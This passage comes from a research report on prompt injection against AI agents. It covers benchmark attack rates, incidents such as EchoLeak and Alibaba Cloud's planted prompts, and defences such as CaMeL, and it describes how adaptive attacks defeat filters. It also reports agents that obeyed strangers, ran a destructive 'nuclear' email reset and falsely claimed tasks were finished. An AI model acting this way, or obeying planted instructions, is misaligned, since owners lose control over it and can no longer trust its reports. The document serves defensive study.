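because extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that the attacker has already broken or cannot break.

The Arena's results fit this explanation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 35%. When Gray Swan took attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model and reran them on the same model, at least half worked again, although first attempts on Claude models had succeeded only about 1% of the time. Success therefore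 depended much more on finding the right text for a scenario than on luck.

Dependence between attempts can also help an attacker. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so the chance of success may rise from one attempt to the next. An attacker willing to steal from any company can look for an easy scenario.

### The newest models

The Arena's 13 models are now at least a generation old, and the best current ones are much harder to hijack. On Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injections, Claude Opus 5 was the hardest to attack. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, where attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time when given 15 tries. Attackers succeeded more often with one try against GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

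Anthropic published this comparison. Companies that took part in the Arena had received the successful attacks on their own models to use in training, so some of the improvement may come from exposure to the style of attack that Gray Swan collects. Gray Swan withheld some of the data to guard against this.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark produced higher rates. It tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and builds its attacks from methods the company has found in use. The attacker's goal may be to steal data, install ransomware or alter a system. Each figure below is for five tries per test case.

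| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Beam 1.0 | 72.9% | ±6.3 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times as often on PromptArmor's benchmark as on Gray Swan's, with a third as many tries. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and promotes its benchmark as having the highest success rates on leading models, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work, though a real attacker would also choose them. The margins of error for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap, so the table does not show which is safer. PromptArmor's list does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

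The result for Beam, an open model from the company Reflection, shows that testing a model does not make it resistant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the Arena and a separate public injection challenge by Gray Swan among the outside tests of Beam before its release.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, reports that attacks through a web browser succeeded 2.64% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. With a protective setting called auto mode switched on, the rate fell to zero. The review says it is now safe in practice to assume that an agent will not be hijacked. Fable 5.2's result on FrontierBreach suggests that this assumption was premature, at least for long office tasks.

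The review also describes a weakness in the system around the model. When Fable's safety classifiers flag a request as risky, an older model answers it instead. Of the 29 successful browser attacks, 21 were against one of these fallback models, nearly always Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguard against risky requests had therefore made browser attacks easier. It also means that a figure published under one model's name can partly measure a different model.

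### Comparing companies' reports

Published results give little basis for comparing companies. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the documents that four developers had published with their models. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent task and showed how attacks succeeded more often with repeated tries. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks on connected services. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo.

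OpenAI later published separate scores for direct and indirect attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect attempts, which arrive in outside content. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect attempts is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the tests were different, so the figures don't show whether the newer model improved.

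In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark and described the model's resistance to attack as broadly comparable to that of its predecessors. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critique from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring summary. Both accounts can be right, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

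### Two weeks with live agents

Benchmarks fix the task and the attacker's goal in advance. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) fixed neither in their laboratory study *Agents of Chaos*, which is separate from the review of the same title by Truong-Le and colleagues. The study used six agents set up with the open-source software OpenClaw, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

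Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. As the researcher kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" solution. It asked the researcher, rather than its owner, to confirm the reset, so the confirmation step did not protect the owner. The agent then went ahead and lost access to its mailbox, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

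A stranger carried out the attack by persisting in an ordinary conversation, without hidden text or a forged record. Most injection benchmarks would not detect this weakness because their attacker never talks to the agent.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such attacks succeed, and their ten breaches in two weeks don't give a rate without a count of failed attempts. Their set-up was also unusually open, because they deliberately let untrusted people into the agents' chat channels, against OpenClaw's security advice. Some failures did not need an attacker. One agent, for example, kept answering emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. The study is good evidence that agents with these permissions can fail badly among strangers, but it provides little evidence about an agent that only its owner can message.

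### From a success rate to a number of victims

Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of pieces of outside content a day. But very few of these contain an attack. If agents read $N$ items, a share $q$ of them contain an attack and each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$N \times q \times p$$

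Khodayari and colleagues found an injection at roughly one web address in 100,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every 100 days. Even if every injection were malicious and worked 0.5% of the time, the agent would obey one about every 55 years. A million such agents, however, would together suffer about 50 successful attacks a day.

The risk is much higher for a chosen victim. Someone who sends ten hostile emails a day to one company's assistant would reach 139 attempts in two weeks. Random browsing is fairly safe for any one user, but a company with something worth stealing should plan for repeated attempts.

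Real attackers may do better or worse than $p = 0.5\%$. They know less about the agent than the Arena's participants did, but many agents run on weaker models than Opus 4.5, and an attacker may need only one success.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports of "attacks" on agents often mix up researchers' demonstrations that a real product is vulnerable, attackers' attempts with no known result, and confirmed losses.

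| Case | Kind of evidence | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration by researchers | Microsoft fixed the flaw; no known victims |
| Injections on public web pages, 2026 | Attempts | Researchers counted the texts, not the agents that obeyed them |
| Hostile posts on Moltbook, 2026 | Attempts | Some agents reportedly acted on them; no rate |
| ClawHavoc skills, 2026 | Criminal campaign | Malicious skills in a public registry; number of victims not established |
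| Alibaba Cloud's prompts, December 2026 | Attempt by a legitimate company | No evidence that an agent sent the data |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Confirmed harm | About $6.3 billion stolen; a hijacked AI tool was one step |

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and place private data in a web address that the software opened automatically. The attack required the employee to ask Copilot a question, but not to open the email or click on anything, and Cross describes it as needing no user interaction. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it and said it knew of no affected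 customers.

Criminals have also tried to attack agents' users directly, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. Its skills contained conventional malware, so users who ran the skills' code could have lost data even if their model resisted every injection.

Planted instructions sometimes come from a company the user already trusts. In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had answered ordinary requests with a long English text addressed to AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked the agent to send back the user's login name, email address and internet address, along with the agent's own task, instructions and list of tools. The developer's requests didn't require any of this information.

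Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered a measure against suspected abuse, that it would use the data only for security, and that it would no longer use prompts as countermeasures. Its explanation does not fully match the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough if it carried the tool's exact identifying text. Those tests were run on one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

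The developer supplied none of the information, and nothing published shows that another agent did. The case is still important because the text arrived over a connection with a valid security certificate, which proved that the response came from Alibaba Cloud but not that its contents were safe to obey. Many benchmarks put hostile text in a stranger's email or comment, and an agent that learned to distrust only strangers could have followed these instructions.

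### The Binance theft

The largest confirmed loss involving an AI tool is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that US investigators attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

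Counting the whole $6.3 billion as the result of an attack on an agent would be misleading. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. An attacker can also hijack a tool in several ways, such as planting text for it to read, which is an injection, or stealing the password of someone who controls it, which is a conventional break-in. The theft does show that an AI tool can be one step in a very costly attack, and that serious criminals now include such tools in their plans.

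### Why known harm may be a poor guide

Many successful attacks may go undetected or unreported. The Arena's participants usually had to hide the attack from the user, and they did so thousands of times. The agent's logs could show what happened, but they are long, and the harmful action may look authorised. Delayed attacks and attacks through several agents are even harder to trace. A company that traces a loss to an injection may prefer not to disclose it.

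This also affects cost estimates. Cross quotes an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. This average can include only breaches that somebody noticed and traced to an injection, so it may be too high for a typical attack. It also does not show how many breaches there were.

Harm can also come long after systems become vulnerable. A hacker described SQL injection publicly in 1998. About a decade later, thieves used it to break into Heartland Payment Systems and other companies and stole data on more than 130 million payment cards. By then, far more databases were connected to the web, and they held far more data worth stealing. Agents are at an earlier stage, and their users are still giving them access to more accounts.

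But there may be few reports because there has been little harm. Criminals have easier methods that still work, such as sending a false invoice to a person. Ready-made prompt injections mostly fail against current models, and an attacker on the open web has to guess what the agent will be doing. The available evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A lack of reported attacks is more informative for some kinds of harm than for others. When an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the unpaid supplier eventually complains, so a long period without such reports would be evidence that these attacks are rare. When an agent copies a mailbox to a stranger or recommends a worse product, nothing goes missing, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

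## Defences and what they cost

To defend an agent against planted instructions, developers can train the model to ignore them, screen text before the model reads it, keep outsiders' text from determining which actions the agent takes, or limit the damage an action can do. These defences usually cause the agent to leave some ordinary work unfinished or to ask its user more questions.

### Training the model to rank instructions by source

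To train a model against injection, developers plant instructions in the data of simulated tasks and adjust the model until it finishes the user's task and ignores the attacker's. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compare two methods. In imitation training, the model learns to copy what it would have done with clean data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task itself and earns the reward

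$$r = U(1 - A)$$

where $U$ is 1 if it completes the user's task and 0 if not, and $A$ is the same for the attacker's task. The model earns nothing for obeying the attacker and nothing for giving up.

Training a model to rank instructions by source does not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B this way, yet an automated search with up to 248 tries per task hijacked it on 37 of 40 tasks.

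Developers usually get their training attacks from an automated attacker. He et al. tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a safer model, using two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and one of their own. They ran each generator against two small models on 560 practice tasks and retrained the models on the attacks that worked. They then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows how many of these tasks the most effective attack hijacked.

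| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on the new generator's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but reinforcement learning on the larger collection left the model easier to hijack than training on the smaller one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons. However, two of those three differences were only one or two tasks, and the two collections for Llama were nearly the same size, so the finding rests mainly on one comparison. Zorz adds that the researchers picked the 40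 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the results describe known weak spots.

The proposed explanation is that the attacks repeated one another. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that trick. RL-Hammer met its requirement for variety partly by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text.

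He and colleagues measured repetition by having a language model describe the trick behind each attack, then scoring from 0 to 1 how well the tricks in a collection explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2. The new generator, which earns extra reward for attacks that earlier tricks do not explain, reached about 0.6. It also collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B) and produced the most resistant models, so a large collection is not harmful if it is varied.

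Training can also make an agent less useful, because a model may learn to stop whenever its data looks suspicious. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 30% after reinforcement learning instead. One reason may be that a single reward for the whole task does not indicate which step went wrong.

PIPETTE, the full system, therefore scores individual tokens as well. For each token $y$ that the model writes, it computes

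$$\log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

and rewards tokens with a high score. The developers can do this in training because they know where the injection is. With PIPETTE, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training. Automated searches hijacked the three models tested on at most 4 of the 40 tasks.

### Screening what the agent reads

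A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that classifies incoming text as safe or hostile. Developers can add one without retraining the agent's model, but false alarms can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, roughly the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, the filter would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. It would raise far fewer per caught attack in a mailbox under deliberate attack.

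Even when a filter correctly detects an attack, it can hinder the user's task, because many filters discard the whole text, including information the task needs. In He and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3-4B agent under attack finished the user's task 44% of the time with no defence and 26% with the filter Prompt Guard.

Developers can also change the prompt, which requires almost no extra resources. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both rely on the model to respond correctly to the markers or the repeated request.

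### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks because its developers knew what those attacks looked like. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

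The main attack on agents was a search that made up to 800 tries per scenario. Like TAP, it used language models to rewrite and score the injections, but it kept a varied set of the best versions. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard attack text on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025.

| Defence | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
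|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (reruns the agent without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better:

- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search reached 96%.
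- StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested.
- Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading a suspicious text. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but an attack that subtly redefined the user's task got past it every time.
- Circuit Breakers and RPO, which defend against jailbreaks, failed 100% and 98% of the time.

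Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get past it. MELON relies on a planted instruction triggering the same tool call even when the agent has only been asked to summarise. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for injections succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. With the description, it produced injections that took effect only during the user's real task, and success rose to 95%.

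A score of zero on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the fixed test could not have shown whether a defence protected that model. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

The search used the agent's responses and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. Many real attackers lack this information, and someone who emails a stranger's assistant may see neither. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, and some defences did increase the effort. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard. Spotlighting also lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the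 paper's conclusion that prompt-based defences add no robustness. A filter can still be worth having against careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues accept.

People found attacks that the search missed. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used for comparison, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

These results also cast doubt on PIPETTE's low hijacking rates. The tests by He and colleagues used a small attacking model with no instructions specific to PIPETTE. Their strongest search hijacked an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign on 12.5% of tasks, far below the 96% Nasr and colleagues achieved against the 70-billion-parameter version. The models and tasks differed, but a stronger attacker who knew how PIPETTE worked would probably beat it more often than the published figures suggest.

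### CaMeL on one email task

Training, filters and reminders all depend on a model judging hostile text correctly. Google DeepMind designed CaMeL on the assumption that a model will sometimes fail, so it restricts what the failure can cause. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

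1. **Plan.** A privileged model reads the request and writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. This model never sees the email.
2. **Fetch.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. **Read.** A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an address. If the email also contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, this model has no way to do so, and the program has no forwarding step.
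4. **Label.** The interpreter gives the address the same untrusted label as the email it came from.
5. **Check.** Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the recipient. If the user already trusts the address, the interpreter sends the message. If not, it can ask the user.

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, but the division alone doesn't stop every attack. A hostile email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and even a sound plan would then send the reminder to the attacker. The labels and the policy check are meant to prevent this.

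They are a form of information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin and blocking actions that untrusted data should not influence. If a program computes a value from $v_1$ to $v_n$, the result's label combines theirs:

$$\ell\big(f(v_1, \dots, v_n)\big) = \ell(v_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(v_n)$$

Here $\ell$ is a value's label, and $\sqcup$ makes the result untrusted if any input is. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's labels also record who may read each value, so a policy can stop a private document from being sent to anyone not allowed to read it.

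CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before anything runs, for example to confirm that an approval comes before any step that disconnects a computer from the network. This could catch some sequences of steps that are acceptable individually but harmful together, although an attacker might still spread the steps over several requests, each with its own plan.

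Labels can also miss indirect influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes such a flaw in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts by marking a customer as rich and removes the mark if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. The mark still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send the mark out.

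Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that it prevents such leaks, except for what someone can learn from whether a program finishes. An agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### The price of a fixed plan

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL because its plan does not depend on outside text, so their attacks would have failed automatically in most scenarios. They also noted that such designs suit a limited range of tasks.

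Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces the completion of ordinary tasks vary widely. In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, the completion rate fell only from 61.9% to 57.7%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence of the same name, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, which checks each tool call against a set policy, each completed 59, though at least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Strict tracking reduced task completion by a similar share in Choi and colleagues' tests on forged records. Much of the variation may come from how strictly each test enforced the policies.

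A fixed plan is especially awkward for an agent that works through a screen, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear. The plan can include branches, such as "if a cookie notice appears, dismiss it", but an attacker can try to trigger the wrong one. Researchers call this branch steering. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice succeeded when there was no extra defence. Checking the page's code stopped some versions of the attack but not others.

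*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the tools and sites available in each branch. The planner also asks the user when only untrusted content could settle a condition. These measures leave the attacker fewer options but interrupt the user more often.

The amount of computing a defence needs also depends on its design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version of Fides, another system that tracks labels, used about 30 times as many because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

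### Planning first when the agent has a memory

Memory can undermine a plan-first design. If a user asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, the planner needs a record on Tuesday that the invoice exists. Giving the planner the invoice's text would expose the planner to any instructions hidden in it.

SPA, designed by Girrens and Wang, shows the planner only a description of each saved item. The planner writes one complete plan per request, and the software checks the labels before running anything. When the plan needs the invoice, the software retrieves it with Monday's label still attached, so an untrusted account number is still marked as untrusted on Tuesday.

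The table shows results on AgentDojo and on the version with linked requests, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano.

| Test | Label checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

With single requests, the label checks stopped only four of the 949 attacks, because planning first had already stopped the others. They also prevented the agent from doing nearly half of its useful work. The test probably understates the benefit of the checks, because its attacks mainly planted instructions, while the labels are most useful against false data, such as an attacker's account number, that the agent saves and uses later.

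The drawbacks largely affect legitimate tasks that need outside data for a sensitive action, such as paying an invoice, where the account number often comes from the invoice itself. Girrens and Wang suggest letting the software raise a value's trust level after an explicit check, such as comparing the invoice's account number with one the company had already verified.

### Permissions, isolation and human approval

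Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when an attacker misleads it. Kim and colleagues rank an agent's actions from replying, through retrieving information, to changing something outside the agent. If the assistant that sent the resignation letter had only been able to draft emails, the letter would have stayed in the drafts folder. A payment tool might pay only known suppliers and enforce a daily limit. A limit on each payment would be weaker, because an attacker could split a large sum into several small ones. The drawback is that someone has to send the drafts and add new suppliers by hand.

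Isolation applies the same idea to the computer the agent runs on. A malicious skill in a separate environment, with no saved passwords and little network access, has less to steal and fewer ways to send it out. But as Truong-Le and colleagues point out, isolation does not stop hostile text from entering the agent's context. It also can't prevent harmful use of an ability the agent needs for its job, such as paying bills.

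An agent can ask a person to approve its riskiest actions, if the requests are rare enough for the person to read. Willison warns that people who are asked constantly may start agreeing to everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged.

The person approving an action also needs accurate information. When Choi and colleagues forged a maintainer's comment, Claude Code's approval request did not provide it. Such requests would be safer if the software supplied the facts instead of the model. For a payment, the request could show the exact account number, the document the number came from and whether the user had paid that account before. CaMeL's labels already contain some of this information.

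A request for approval also has to reach the right person. In the OpenClaw study, one went to a stranger instead of the agent's owner. Even the right person can miss a harmful plan if they approve its steps one at a time.

### Measures between agents

A digital signature can prove which agent sent a message to another. A payment agent can then reject an order from an impostor, and an operator can cancel one agent's access without stopping the rest. If registering each identity also requires a fee, creating many false ones becomes more expensive for an attacker.

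But a signature does not show where the content of a message came from.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show how this defeats a team in which CaMeL protects every agent. A user asks an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator treat the database's contents as untrusted, so the instruction does not change their plans. The orchestrator then puts the summary into its order to a notification agent, which treats the whole order as coming from its user. That agent's planner reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the outsider.

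The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. The receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The Slack example shows that an attacker who targets the gap between agents can get past CaMeL on each agent, so the small difference in averages understates the benefit of multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

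A checking agent also needs evidence other than the email that misled the payment agent. It could consult a supplier record that predates the email, or have a person phone the supplier on a number already on file.

### Can secure design replace resistance?

Few defences in the literature are well supported by evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them. Protection was strong in 32 of those (11.5%), partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the safeguard dealt with the attack's main mechanism and made the attack unlikely to succeed under the conditions tested.

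These counts do not show how safe a well-defended agent is. Researchers presenting a new attack may test it on simple defences to show that those defences fail, which adds to the "limited" group. The AgentPoison paper, for example, added two such results. The strong ratings could also be too generous, since they depend on how hard researchers tried to break each defence. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that some of the 32 might not survive an adaptive attacker.

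OpenAI said in December 2025 that it did not expect to ever solve prompt injection completely. It keeps finding new attacks and retraining the model. Supporters of security by design reply that an agent can be safe even if its model can still be deceived. Willison considers catching 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. CaMeL instead blocks certain actions whether or not the model has been deceived.

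The two positions are closer than they seem. CaMeL's developers say they have not solved prompt injection, citing the work of writing policies and the burden on users. A research paper excerpted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences rely on current language models, and recommends building agents for narrower jobs.

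The disagreement is therefore about how much useful work an agent can plan before it reads anything. An agent can plan in advance how to send Bob a reminder, but not how to follow the instructions in a manager's next email, because the steps are in the email. More capable models should write better plans, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest that this will recover some of the lost usefulness. But better planning would not help with many of the tasks that SPA rejected, because they required a sensitive action based on outside data. Those tasks need a fixed rule, a person or a model to determine whether to trust the data. If a model does this, the agent's safety again depends on how well that model resists deception.
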